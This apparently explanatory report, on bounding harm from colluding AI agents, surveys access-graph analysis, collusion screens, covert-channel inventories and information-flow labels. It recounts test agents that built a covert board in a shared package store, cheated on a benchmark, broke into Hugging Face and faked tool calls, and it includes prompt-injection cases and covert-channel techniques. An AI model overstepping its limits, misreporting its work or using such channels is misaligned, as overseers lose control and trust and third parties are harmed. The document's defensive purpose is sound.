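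Bishop also separates theft from help that an honest person gives by accident. Alice has a key to a vault and will not share the secret documents inside. Bobby, the head of building security, can open the desk where she leaves the key, copy it, and read the documents whenever he likes. Cathy sits behind Alice and can read over her shoulder. Bishop classes only Bobby's access as theft, because Cathy depends on Alice reading where Cathy can see. Both count towards an upper bound, but Alice can stop Cathy by reading in the vault, while stopping Bobby requires changing who holds the keys.

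### The fewest agents needed

Snyder also worked out the smallest number of conspirators that could pass a right to someone who lacks it. He first finds each agent's reach, meaning everything it could take rights from or deliver rights to without help. He then draws a new graph of only the agents, with a line between any two whose reaches overlap in a place where one can leave a right for the other. Snyder proved that the minimum is the number of agents, counting both ends, on the shortest path from an agent that can obtain the right to an agent that can deliver it to the recipient.

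Bishop extended the method to information by including reading and writing in each agent's reach. Stealing information never takes more conspirators than stealing the right to read it, and sometimes takes fewer. In the original office, two agents can leak the records, but no number of agents can give Publisher the right to open them, because nobody holds a take or grant right.

These counts can help a company decide which permissions to remove. Suppose the company is considering removing one permission, and that Approver also writes a log of its decisions, which Publisher reads to tell suppliers when to expect payment.

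| Permission removed | Fewest agents that must act to leak records |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Approver's permission to read the notebook | 2 |
| Publisher's permission to read the notebook | 3 |
| Reader's permission to write to the notebook | No listed route |

Removing Approver's access to the notebook achieves nothing here because Reader and Publisher can still use it. Removing Publisher's access forces the records to go through Approver and its log. Reader's permission to write matters most because every route depends on it. If the company needs that permission for ordinary work, it could break both routes by removing Publisher's access to both the notebook and the log.

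A count of three would also reduce the bound on leaked records to zero if the company could show that no more than two agents would ever take part, including any that are deceived into helping. Deceived agents matter because the count includes every agent that must act, whether or not it knows what it is doing. For example, Reader might be the only disloyal agent, but persuade an honest Approver to copy disguised records into the log and then an honest Publisher to send them out.

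The shortest path can understate the number of agents needed when a step requires several at once. If a payment needs two approvers, stealing money takes three agents, but a path from Payer through either approver to the bank account contains only two. This error is safe because it overstates the risk, but it hides the benefit of the second approver. The union calculation avoids the error by listing both approvals as prerequisites.

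In *Extending The Take-Grant Protection System*, Frank and Bishop (1996) find all the possible transfers at once by applying the take-grant and information rules until nothing changes. They ignore removals, and they consider only one new file per agent because a second would add no power. In the worst case, the running time grows with the fourth power of the total number of agents and files, so doubling that number could make the computation take 16 times as long. For a total of 50 agents and files, 50⁴ is only 6.25 million.

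Frank and Bishop then give each step a weight and search for the routes with the lowest total weight, so a company unable to watch every link can choose which to watch. They set aside the search for the most probable route because they thought it computationally intractable. If the steps are independent, though, it is an ordinary shortest-path problem, with the negative logarithm of each step's probability as its length. A more serious difficulty is that conspirators may choose a longer route to avoid being seen. In Frank and Bishop's example, software pirates avoid a short route because it passes through the site of an anti-piracy group.

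After a theft, the same analysis can narrow the list of suspects. Bishop (1996) applied his count to a network for this purpose in *Conspiracy and Information Flow in the Take-Grant Protection Model*. But Snyder warned that conspirators might hide what they had done by deleting the rights they had used. An investigator who has only the current permissions could then clear a guilty agent, so the company needs a record of past permissions that the agents cannot change.

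## Screening a set of agents for dangerous combinations

A screen looks for a few combinations already known to be dangerous, such as an agent that can read private data and can reach another agent that can send data outside. It is cruder than take-grant analysis, which traces every transfer that the permissions allow. Security researchers were building such screens for phone apps a decade before companies had AI agents.

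### Colluding phone apps

Android runs each app in isolation, and an app needs permission to read the user's contacts or use the internet. But *Android Inter-App Communication Threats and Detection Techniques* (2016) points out that when an app reached protected data through another app, Android did not check whether the first app had asked for permission itself. Soundcomber, a demonstration program from 2011, exploited this gap with two apps that together stole banking credentials.

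*Detection of App Collusion Potential Using Logic Programming* (Blasco, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives rules for finding groups of apps that could cause harm together. Under these rules, a group can steal information if one app can access sensitive data and pass it, directly or through other apps, to one that can send data off the phone. A group can steal money if an app that can spend it receives information from another app. A group can misuse the phone if an app with an outside connection can pass commands to one that controls a component such as the camera. The rules don't test for intent, so they also flag a map app that shares a location with a social media app.

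The researchers tested the rules on eleven apps they had written themselves. The rules found every colluding group and also flagged eight harmless combinations. They missed nothing only because the program could detect every channel the test apps used.

Real apps were harder to screen. Up to 40% of the 50,174 apps in Blasco and colleagues' collection could read and write the phone's shared storage. The program could not tell which files each app used, so it would have treated all of those apps as connected to one another. The researchers removed shared storage and more than a thousand common types of message from the list of channels. At least 70% of the apps then showed no potential to collude over the contacts, text messages and account details that the search covered. The search also found the first real group of colluding apps that the researchers knew of, which coordinated through a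 software library they all contained. But Blasco and colleagues acknowledge that apps their program cleared might be colluding through a channel it did not track.

*Towards Automated Android App Collusion Detection* (Asăvoae, Blasco and colleagues, 2016) scored pairs of apps by their combined permissions. Its program reported a pair if the score reached 0.50 and the two apps could communicate. On fourteen test apps, this method found only two of the four colluding groups. It missed one pair that stole the phone's location because the pair scored 0.47. A lower cut-off would have caught that pair but also caused more false alarms. The method missed another pair because the software that looked for communication channels ignored the one those apps used.

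Asăvoae and colleagues also traced data through the code of a few apps. This let them distinguish the apps that stole location data from a harmless pair with the same channel, whose receiving app never published the location. An AI agent's next action can't be traced through code this way, so a screen for agents has to rely mainly on permissions and channels.

### Rules of thumb for a single agent

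As a rule of thumb for screening a single AI agent, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Language models follow instructions in the text they read and cannot reliably tell where those instructions came from. An attacker who can get text into such an agent's input can therefore tell it to fetch the private data and send it out. Willison distrusts filters advertised as catching 95% of these attacks, because an attacker can keep rewording the instruction until one version gets through.

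Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not operate without supervision, such as a person approving its actions.

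The office agents can each pass this test and still leak the records together. Reader has A and B, because customers supply some of the text in the records it reads. Its ability to write to the notebook need not count as C, because only the company's own agents can open the notebook, and Meta accepts a design in which an agent with A and B can send email only to trusted recipients. Publisher has only C, because it has no permission to read customer records and the company regards the notebook as trustworthy. An instruction hidden in a customer's address field could still get the records out through the two agents.

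The rule would catch this if the company counted everything that could reach each agent through the others. Publisher would then have all three properties, because it can receive both untrusted input and private data through Reader. Meta's example of a coding agent with B and C suggests a partial remedy, which is to filter everything the agent reads according to who wrote it. In a group, this works only if agents keep the record of who wrote the text when they copy or summarise a customer's words for one another.

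The words "within one session" leave a similar gap, because one agent in two sessions is as dangerous here as two agents. The agent could read an attacker's instruction in the first session, save it in a file, and obey it in the second, which seems to contain only trusted material.

Neither rule covers every harm. In his November 2025 post *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected that untrusted input and the ability to change state can do damage even without private data. For example, a false invoice could persuade Payer and Approver to send money to a thief. Meta also says its rule does not cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.

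The Rule of Two would require supervision if it were applied to the whole office, because the four agents together have all three properties. Most groups of agents that do useful work probably do too, so the rule does little to help a company find the worst combinations.

### Distances in the least-autonomy model

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes ranking the links between agents by how far they reach across an organisation. The model starts with a tree that has the organisation at the top, its divisions and teams as branches, and its individual resources, such as a file or a queue, as leaves.

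The base distance between two resources depends on the smallest unit that contains both. If that unit is *D* levels below the top, the distance is 1 ÷ 2^(2*D* + 1), so each extra level divides it by four. Parisel's example has these values:

| Smallest unit containing both resources | *D* | Base distance |
|---|---|---|
| The whole enterprise | 0 | 1/2 |
| Operations | 1 | 1/8 |
| Finance, a department of Operations | 2 | 1/32 |
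| Controls, a team in Finance | 3 | 1/128 |

The model then multiplies each distance by a number between 1 and 2 to account for sensitivity. The multiplier is higher for resources whose secrecy or accuracy matters, and a resource inherits the labels of every unit above it. When two resources have different multipliers, the model uses the larger. No multiplier can more than double a distance, so two resources in the same team are always closer together than two whose smallest common unit is the department.

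In the example, one of ten agents can write to Wire Transfers, which belongs to Finance, and another can read Release Manifest, which belongs to Engineering. Both departments are in Operations, so *D* is 1. Both resources have a multiplier of 1.75:

1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875

Parisel calls this figure the blast radius, but it measures distance on the organisation chart, regardless of how much damage the two agents could do. For example, reading a file and deleting it are at distance zero because both actions concern the same resource.

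### The influence graph

Two agents "meet" if one can write to something the other can read, or if they can exchange messages. A meeting through a shared resource runs one way, from the writer to the reader. Parisel treats a message link as two-way, because an agent that only receives tasks can still influence the sender through the results it returns.

Each meeting then gets a score. For a shared resource, the score is the greatest distance between anything the writer can write and anything the reader can read. For a message link, it is the greatest distance between any permission of one agent and any permission of the other. Only links that score at least θ, a threshold the organisation chooses, are kept in the influence graph. One agent can influence another if a chain of these links leads from the first to the second, and the model counts all the permissions along the chain as within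 the first agent's reach.

The model reports possible collusion between agents *U* and *V* in any of three cases:

- Authorisation composition: *U* can approve *V*'s access to something, and *U* can influence *V*.
- Decision manipulation: *U* can approve *V*'s access to something, and *V* can influence *U*.
- Cross-domain exposure: *U* can influence *V*, and the organisation has declared that something within *U*'s reach must stay separate from something within *V*'s.

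The organisation has to list which approvals release what, and which parts of its business must stay separate.

The agent that writes to Wire Transfers can also write to a queue of signing authorisations, which the agent that reads Release Manifest can read. The queue connects the two agents, and their score is 0.21875. Parisel sets θ at exactly this value to catch links that cross from Finance to Engineering, so the model keeps the link. An entry in the queue can release the manifest, which makes this a case of authorisation composition.

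In another pair, which illustrates decision manipulation, one agent requests a release and writes the evidence for it, and the other reads that evidence and decides whether to approve the release. The link from requester to decider also scores 0.21875. Raising θ by any amount would leave both pairs unflagged.

Parisel's full test of least autonomy also requires that the organisation has authorised every link and that the span of each agent's reach does not exceed a second limit, set at 0.5 in the example. One isolated agent breaks that limit because it can write audit evidence in one division and read legal files in another.

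### Screening the office

Suppose the office company has three departments directly below the top. Customer Service has the customer records, Communications has the notebook and the outside mail, and Finance has the payment queue and the bank account. With every multiplier at 1, two resources in the same department are 1/8 apart, and two in different departments are 1/2 apart. The company keeps θ at 0.21875. It declares that customer records and outside mail must stay separate, and that Approver's consent releases the payments Payer has queued.

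Payer can write to the queue, and Approver can read the queue and the notebook. The queue and the notebook are 1/2 apart, so the model keeps the link from Payer to Approver and reports decision manipulation.

Reader and Publisher are linked by a shared notebook, which is the only thing Reader can write to and the only thing Publisher can read. Because the notebook's distance from itself is zero, the link drops out of the model and produces no warning. The score leaves out Reader's access to the records and Publisher's access to outside mail, the permissions that make the leak possible. If the two exchanged messages instead of sharing a notebook, all their permissions would count, the score would be 1/2, and the link would be flagged as cross-domain exposure.

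| Pair | Phone-app rules | Least autonomy, θ = 0.21875 | Least autonomy, θ = 0 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader and Publisher | Flagged | Not flagged | Flagged | 40,000 records |
| Payer and Approver | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | $100,000 a day |
| Reader and Approver | Flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged | None |

The phone-app rules find both harmful pairs. They also raise a false alarm about Reader and Approver, because Approver can move money and receives information from Reader through the notebook.

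The model's warning about Payer and Approver is correct, but their score is high only because Approver can read the notebook, which plays no part in the theft. If the company withdrew that permission, the score would fall to zero and the warning would disappear, but the pair could still steal $100,000 a day.

### Whether a clean result gives an upper bound

With a positive threshold, a clean result doesn't show that the agents are harmless. Parisel's example drops a real link. The decider writes its decision to a queue that the requester reads, but everything involved belongs to the Controls team, so the link scores only 1.75 × 1/128, or about 0.0137. The omission does no harm there because the link in the other direction already exposes the pair. If the requester supplied no evidence, that other link would not exist, and the model would report nothing even though the decider could still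 approve a release that the requester should not have.

The threshold misses a class of schemes in the same way. If two agents interact through a shared resource and all their permissions are within Finance, they can score at most 2 × 1/32, or 0.0625, even with the highest multiplier. A threshold of 0.21875 will therefore never flag two agents in that department when one prepares false payments and the other approves them. Accountants have traditionally required two people for payments to prevent this kind of fraud.

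Setting θ to zero removes the problem, because the model then keeps every meeting. Parisel proves that neither lowering θ nor adding agents to a coalition ever removes a finding. But finding nothing at θ = 0 is only reliable if the lists of channels, approvals and separated domains are complete. A harm that involves neither an approval nor a declared separation would not appear. Parisel also acknowledges that the model leaves out timing and workflow state, and so may underestimate risk as well as overestimate it.

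Message links have the opposite effect. If the four office agents could all message one another, every pair would score 1/2, every agent could influence every other, and the model would flag every approval and separation the company had listed. Treating these links as two-way is a sensible precaution, since a reply can carry a hidden instruction as easily as a request can. But it also means the screen may stop distinguishing between agents when they communicate freely, which is when a company most needs help deciding what to change.

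The model also does not quantify the harm, and Parisel leaves numerical bounds on coalitions to future work. There is little evidence for the model. The ten-agent example is invented, with cases built to show each kind of result, and nobody has yet reported how many real dangers the screen finds or how many false alarms it raises.

Screening with a positive threshold may still help a company decide what to review first, as long as it calculates the bound from the union of permissions. The screen is also quick to run. For 50 agents with 20 permissions each, scoring every link takes at most 980,000 comparisons.

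### Blocking combinations while agents work

SEAgent, an access-control framework that Ji and colleagues published in January 2026, checks for dangerous combinations as they arise. It keeps a graph of the information passing among the user, the agents, their tools and their databases. Before a tool runs, SEAgent compares the path leading to it with a list of policies, each of which is a rule to allow the action, block it or ask the user.

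The policies rely on labels. Developers label each tool by the sensitivity of what it does and by whether its output is private or trustworthy, and they label each agent as trusted or unverified. Ji and colleagues tested four policies, which block:

- sensitive actions that follow unverified content from outside
- email that follows highly sensitive personal data
- sensitive actions that follow material from an unverified database
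- sensitive actions by an unverified agent, or by another agent acting on its message.

Most of the tests covered attacks on single agents. On AgentDojo, a benchmark with 74 tools for tasks such as banking and travel, hidden instructions succeeded against an unprotected agent 39.14% of the time. They succeeded 0.82% of the time against IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that keeps tools apart, and never against SEAgent. SEAgent also stopped every attack in InjecAgent, a benchmark with 80 tools, including a version with the instructions hidden in a database. These results assume correct labels, which a language model proposed and people corrected.

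The evidence that SEAgent stops attacks that pass from one agent to another is a case study, because the researchers found no large benchmark for such attacks. In the case study, a user installs a web-search agent whose hidden instructions tell it to ask the household's smart-lock agent to open the front door. The lock agent is trustworthy, but it complies. When SEAgent is running, it blocks the call because the search agent is labelled unverified and the unlocking tool highly sensitive. The same policy applies when an unverified agent calls a sensitive tool itself.

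Ji and colleagues ran SEAgent on groups of five and nine agents that arranged mortgages and travel. The protected groups completed slightly more tasks than unprotected groups on the travel benchmark and clearly more on the mortgage benchmark. But the tools were simulated, and the researchers left out the labels and the blocking, so these runs don't measure how often the policies would stop attacks or interrupt legitimate work in a group.

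In the office, SEAgent would stop Reader from leaking the records by messaging Publisher directly. The path to the outgoing email would begin with highly sensitive personal data, so the policy would block it whatever either agent intended. A leak through the notebook is harder to stop. SEAgent's graph shows each use of a tool as a separate point, so nothing appears to connect Reader's writing in the notebook with Publisher's reading of it. The graph also resets after each round, which covers everything the agents do in response to one request. The company could label the notebook as highly sensitive personal data, but then Publisher couldn't send any email after reading it, including the emails it is supposed to send.

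Ji and colleagues assume that agents overstep their task only when adversarial input prompts them to. If Payer and Approver were trusted and began stealing unprompted, none of the four policies would apply, and SEAgent allows any action that no policy forbids. A theft that began with a supplier's false invoice would trigger the policy on outside content, but so would a genuine invoice from the same supplier.

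Blocking at run time can still help to establish an upper bound, because the analyst can remove a path from the access graph if software refuses every call that would use it. For example, SEAgent's policies could justify removing the path from an unverified agent to the door lock, provided that the labels are correct and every message passes through the framework. Paths that no policy mentions have to stay in the graph, because SEAgent allows them by default. A company that wanted a bound would need to block every path except those its work requires. With the permissive default, SEAgent wrongly blocked only two of 214 ordinary tasks in a test, but a stricter default could block many more.

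## Checking that agents assumed to be separate are separate

Suppose the office company wants to stop Reader from leaking customer records through Publisher. It gives Publisher a new notebook that only staff can write in, and checks that no other agent passes Publisher anything. If Reader and Publisher cannot communicate, and nobody else helps them, the most they can leak drops from 40,000 records to zero. But if both use the same search tool, and Publisher can see Reader's searches, the most they can leak is still 40,000.

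The union of permissions avoids this problem for agents inside the coalition, because it assumes they share everything. But the analyst still needs a list of channels to decide which agents belong in the coalition and which outsiders can reach it. One missing channel can make the bound false.

### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes the problem of stopping a program from leaking the data it works on. In his example, a customer gives confidential data to a service owned by someone else, and the service has to use the data without passing any of it to the service's owner. Lampson wanted rules that would hold for any program, including one written to leak, and accepted that some useful programs might not work under them.

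A service with no access to its owner's files and messages can still leak information about a customer through the bill, because the owner has to receive a copy. A service that charges $100.37 could be using the last two digits to report that the customer is 37 years old. Lampson thought a strict format for bills could cut the leak to between a few bits and a few tens of bits. To remove it, he proposed that the customer work out the bill from published prices and the service only accept or reject the job, much as suppliers do with purchase orders.

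Lampson distinguished channels intended to carry information, such as the bill, from covert channels, which are not intended to carry it. For example, a service can vary its load on the computer, and another program can detect the resulting changes in speed. He put files and other storage in a separate class. Searching for covert channels is not enough, because the service's owner is supposed to receive the bill, and the bill can carry more than a price. In the office, Payer could choose payment amounts that spell out a message to Approver.

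Lampson's strictest rule forbids a confined program from calling any other program, but he considered this impractical. A looser rule allows such calls if the other program is also confined, or if the customer trusts it not to leak information or help others leak it. Under this rule, the company would have to justify every service that two supposedly separate agents share.

Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in even a moderately complex system. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues that removing every channel is practically impossible with sufficiently capable AI agents, partly because nobody can fully specify how they will behave.

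### Making the inventory

*Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (Kemmerer, 1983) describes a systematic way to look for channels, and UC Davis (2026) still lists the method in its course slides. The analyst makes a table with a row for each attribute of each shared resource and a column for each operation. Each cell records whether the operation can change the attribute, reveal it, or both. The table lists attributes separately because a program that cannot read a file may still be able to learn its size or whether another program has locked it.

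An analyst can adapt the method to AI agents as follows:

1. List everything that more than one agent can affect or observe, including the services that run the agents.
2. For each attribute of each item, record which agents can change it and which can observe it.
3. For each pair of agents, in both directions, collect everything the first can change and the second can observe.
4. Add indirect routes until no more appear.
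5. Record the evidence for each claim that a route does not exist.

These are some of the places to look:

- **Files and memory:** names, sizes and dates as well as contents, and anything that remains after a run ends.
- **Caches and package stores** (services from which agents install software): whether one agent's requests leave traces that another can see.
- **Logs:** error messages and usage records as well as the main log.
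- **Shared accounts:** settings, remaining allowances and whether the account is locked.
- **Timing:** delays that one agent can cause and another can notice.
- **Permitted messages:** length, wording, order and whether the agent sends one at all. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, includes all of these among the channels it cannot fully remove.

Four agents make 12 pairs when each direction counts separately, and 1,200 agents make 1,438,800. Starting from the shared items makes the work manageable, because one entry can cover all agents with identical access.

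Kemmerer illustrates indirect routes with a login program that reads the password file and then updates a list of active users. A program that can read only that list might still learn something about a password. The office also had an indirect route when Publisher could read Approver's log.

The method increases confidence that the list is complete, but Kemmerer says it does not guarantee this. He also gives criteria for timing channels, though according to UT Austin's *Detecting Covert Channels*, the table works only for storage channels. His model has one processor, which runs one program at a time. AI agents often run in parallel, so the analyst should treat any processor or queue they share as a possible timing channel.

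Agents can also communicate without running at the same time. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes tests at the UK AI Security Institute in which agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate runs. An inventory of only the agents in the current run would miss this coordination.

A permission's name can also mislead. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that researchers found 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were supposed to have read-only access to the internet, but they found a way to write to the wiki and used it to pool answers and share ways around their restrictions. The analyst therefore has to record everything a tool can change, even if the tool is labeled "read-only".

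### Recording tests and assumptions

After separating Reader from Publisher, the company might record its evidence like this:

| Shared item | Can Reader use it to reach Publisher? | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's notebook | No | Publisher's account tried to open it, and the system refused | Tested |
| Search tool | No | Two test accounts could not see each other's searches | Tested |
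| Package store | No | The supplier's manual | Assumed |
| Response times | No | None | Assumed |

Any "yes" test result would go into the access graph as an ordinary arrow. Each test also needs a date and a software version, because an update could open a closed channel.

A failed attempt shows only that one method did not work, so it is safer to stop sharing the item. If Reader and Publisher had separate package stores on separate machines, a flaw in one store would not by itself connect the agents. Kemmerer's method likewise excludes resources that only one program can use.

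The company should also record which software enforces each separation. Several rows that look independent may all depend on one service, so a single flaw in that service could make them all wrong.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on the ExploitGym benchmark broke into Hugging Face. Each agent in ExploitGym has to exploit a given software flaw and retrieve some data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents were supposed to work without internet access or contact with one another. Each had its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, but they all installed software from the same package store.

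The agents were wrongly assumed to stay separate while sharing a store. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. As they understood it, the store's makers had not explicitly designed it to prevent users from communicating. Agents looking for ways to cheat noticed signs of one another in the store and began using it to communicate. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, running code on dozens of its servers and obtaining a limited amount of private data.

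Most of the agents on the board were stuck. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed there. Many agents had already worked out their flags by cheating, but they believed the scoring software would check how they had done it. OpenAI's version of the software did not check this, so the flags they already had would have passed. According to Wijk and colleagues, these agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

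An analyst working from the intended design would have estimated that no outside servers were at risk, whether from one agent or from all of them. That estimate assumed that the agents could not reach the internet and could not reach one another. To separate the effects of these two assumptions, suppose that OpenAI stopped every agent after 50 hours of work (an invented limit).

| Assumptions that fail | Most work one agent can put into an outside attack | Most work 1,200 agents can put into one joint attack |
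|---|---|---|
| Neither | None | None |
| No contact between agents | None | None |
| No internet access | 50 hours | No joint attack, only separate attempts of 50 hours |
| Both | 50 hours | 60,000 hours |

If breaking into a particular company took at least 500 hours, no isolated agent could do it within its time limit, but any ten connected agents might. The union of permissions would not show this difference, because 1,200 agents with identical permissions have the same list as one. Connecting them adds no permissions but pools their time and discoveries. An analyst will rarely know the minimum time an attack takes, though, so a time limit on each agent is a weak basis for a bound even when the agents are isolated.

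Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that a lone agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a much longer run, but they say they would need more experiments to know how hard the milestones were. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. For example, one might disable its own target to find out whether an easier version would replace it. Anderson cites Anthropic results in which groups of agents found about as many software flaws as separate agents that processed the same amount of text, although he expects coordination to help more in real attacks.

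The two assumptions did not fail independently, because the agents used the package store both to communicate and to reach the internet.

OpenAI says it had "tested and validated" the sandbox, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in the package store. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on July 5 did not know about the board or understand its significance. They had the store rebuilt, which incidentally erased the messages, and the tests resumed. By July 8 the agents had a new board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. With a shared inventory, the May sighting could have changed the store's entry from "assumed closed" to "open", and the entry would have stayed "open" until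 somebody showed that the rebuilt store was closed.

Even the investigators could not list every channel the agents used. Besides the main board, the agents communicated through other parts of the package store and through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that passed through the store. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained tool calls that agents had faked. The fakes the researchers found were small tests, but the researchers could not rule out having missed others. A transcript that an agent can alter is therefore poor evidence that a channel is closed.

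### Whether to remove permitted channels

The Google DeepMind researchers whose agents cheated at mathematics think that agents turn to unmonitored channels when they are denied permitted ones. The Indian Express quotes them as saying that the choice is now between groups that form by accident through ungoverned channels and groups that people design with governance in mind.

The Hugging Face incident gives their argument some support, since OpenAI had provided no channel and the agents made one. But OpenAI believes the habit began when models trained to work in teams carried that behaviour into tasks meant for one agent. If so, a permitted channel might not have prevented it. The DeepMind run did not test the claim either. Its agents had permitted channels from the start, and the cheating spread through one of them.

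Some evidence also suggests that seeing other agents' messages makes an agent less reliable. Laurmaa's *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* describes an experiment at Check Point, a security company. An agent had to write a financial report that required a file from a forbidden folder, so the correct response was to say that it was blocked. The agent could read a board where the researchers had posted scripted messages from ten teammates. It opened the folder in 44% of runs when no teammate changed its mind about obeying the rule, 74% when four did and 98% when eight did.

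When teammates argued for breaking the rule, however, violations fell from 33% to between 9% and 17%. In more than 400 violations that followed a change of mind, the agent's explanations never mentioned a teammate's influence, so someone reading only those explanations would have missed the cause. Check Point sells software to control agents, and its researchers adjusted the task so that the agent would start out undecided. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often agents break rules in ordinary work.

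Developers can monitor agents without giving them a way to talk to each other. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved the system using what it learned from the incident.

If a bound treats every agent as hostile, adding a channel cannot lower it, and removing one lowers it only if no other route remains. Turning off a messaging feature is unlikely to close every route while the agents share a package store, an account and a log. Lecture slides from Portland State University (2007) identify shared resources as the root cause of covert channels. They also quote Lipner, who wrote in 1975 that closing covert channels, unlike closing other kinds of channel, seemed to reduce performance unreasonably.

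A company that wants a low bound should start by removing shared resources that the agents do not need. OpenAI is building more isolated sandboxes and using its models to test their boundaries continuously with simulated attacks. Where agents must share something, monitoring the channel may help people notice trouble sooner, but the company should still treat those agents as connected when it calculates the bound.

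### Stating a bound when the list may be incomplete

An analyst who is unsure of the inventory can give two figures, together with the assumptions that separate them. For the office, the statement might read:

> Reader and Publisher together cannot disclose any customer records if neither the package store nor response times can carry data from Reader to Publisher. We have not tested either assumption. If either is false, or if we have missed a channel, the two agents could disclose all 40,000 records.

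The higher figure should depend on as few assumptions as possible. The figure of 40,000 records is very reliable because the company has no more records to lose. The $100,000 limit on daily theft is less reliable because it depends on the payment system, and a stolen administrator's password might let Payer raise its own limit. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used login details they found exposed on the internet.

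Working out what would happen if each assumption failed also shows which to test first. For example, a hidden channel from Reader to Payer would add $100,000 a day to Reader's bound, because Reader could then deceive both Payer and Approver. If all four agents use one package store, a flaw in it could open that channel and several others, so the store deserves more attention than a log that only two agents share.

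Sometimes a company cannot close a channel but can show that it is slow. Lampson suggested limiting the capacity of covert channels as a cheaper alternative for customers who can tolerate some leakage. The company could then replace the zero in its statement with a limit on how much data could leak each day. It would still need the higher figure in case it had missed another channel.

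## Tracking who could learn what

Cutting Publisher off from the notebook would stop it from leaking customer records, but Publisher may need the notebook for its work. Information-flow control is a less drastic remedy. Software labels each piece of data, keeps the label attached as agents copy or rewrite the data, and blocks any action that would send the data somewhere its label forbids. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary access control, which determines whether an agent may use a tool but not where the data goes afterwards.

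### Labels and how they combine

A label attached to data can record who may read it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which users A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another. Only B and C may then read a text that draws on both. A label can also record who might have written the data, which helps in judging how far to trust it. The label on the combined text lists everyone who might have written either document, because any of them could have influenced it.

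When one input has a stricter label than the others, the output takes that label. Combining secret and public data produces secret data, and combining trusted and untrusted data produces untrusted data. In the example with four users, neither document has a stricter label than the other, so the output needs a new label just strict enough to cover both. Mathematicians call this label the join of the two and write it with the symbol ⊔. Denning set out the scheme in 1976.

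Software can then compare the label with what an agent is trying to do. Under the usual rule for secrecy, given in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), a tool call may send data out only if every recipient is allowed to read it. For trust, *SPA* (2026) gives the principle that untrustworthy data should not influence actions that need trustworthy inputs.

### A customer record in the office

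Suppose that only staff and the four agents may read customer records, and call this label "internal". Reader and Publisher are both hostile and try to leak a record:

1. Reader opens the record. From then on, everything Reader writes is internal.
2. Reader disguises the record as a newsletter and puts it in the notebook. The software labels the entry internal, whatever its wording.
3. Publisher reads the entry along with a public price list. The join of internal and public is internal, so everything Publisher writes is now internal too.
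4. Publisher tries to mail the newsletter to an outsider. Outsiders may not read internal data, so the software refuses.

The label doesn't depend on wording, so it still applies to the disguised data, which a filter that looked for customer data might have missed. The maximum number of records the pair can mail out falls from 40,000 to zero, even though neither agent is doing its job.

The drawback is that Publisher can't write to anyone outside until it restarts without the internal entry. The company could instead allow only public entries in the notebook, so that the software blocks Reader at step 2. Publisher could then keep writing to customers, but Approver would have to get any internal notes elsewhere.

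Trust labels protect payments in a similar way. Customers supply part of each record, so anything Reader writes after opening a record is labeled untrusted. If Approver reads such an entry, the software stops it from approving payments, so a customer can no longer use the notebook to persuade it to approve one. But Payer and Approver might steal while working only from trusted data, and the labels wouldn't stop them, so the bound on theft stays at $100,000 a day. The company could label everything Payer writes as untrusted, but then Approver could never approve a payment.

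### What the guarantee requires

The zero for customer records covers only data that the agents copy or rewrite. Costa and colleagues show that label tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. A fixed sequence of tool calls has this property if running it on any two versions of the company's stored data that differ only in their secret parts produces data with identical public parts.

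Fixing the sequence misses some leaks, because an agent's choice of what to do can depend on a secret. Suppose the office has two finished newsletters, both public. After reading a record, Publisher could send the first if the customer is in debt and the second if not. If the software checks only the contents of what goes out, either newsletter passes, but an outside accomplice learns whether the customer is in debt. With enough such choices, Publisher could reveal a whole record.

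A stricter property, noninterference, would close the gap by requiring that secrets have no effect on what outsiders can observe. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because an agent that had read anything secret could, in effect, no longer use any tool with public results.

Even explicit secrecy depends on correct labels. If an employee pastes customer names into a public file, the software will let Publisher send the file. The software must also cover every channel. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives chat replies their own label, since a reply can leak data as easily as an email can. Costa and colleagues' basic design checks only tool calls, although a company could add a check on replies. Their model excludes timing and the length of network messages, so an analyst would have to account for those separately.

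The checks also have to run outside the language model. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt that told an agent to verify identity and consent whenever it received a request for private information. The paper's attacks did not look like requests. In one, the attacker invited the agent to fill in its part of a shared document. Three such attacks extracted 43.8% to 75.6% of the private items, compared with 3% or less for older attacks that the prompt was meant to resist.

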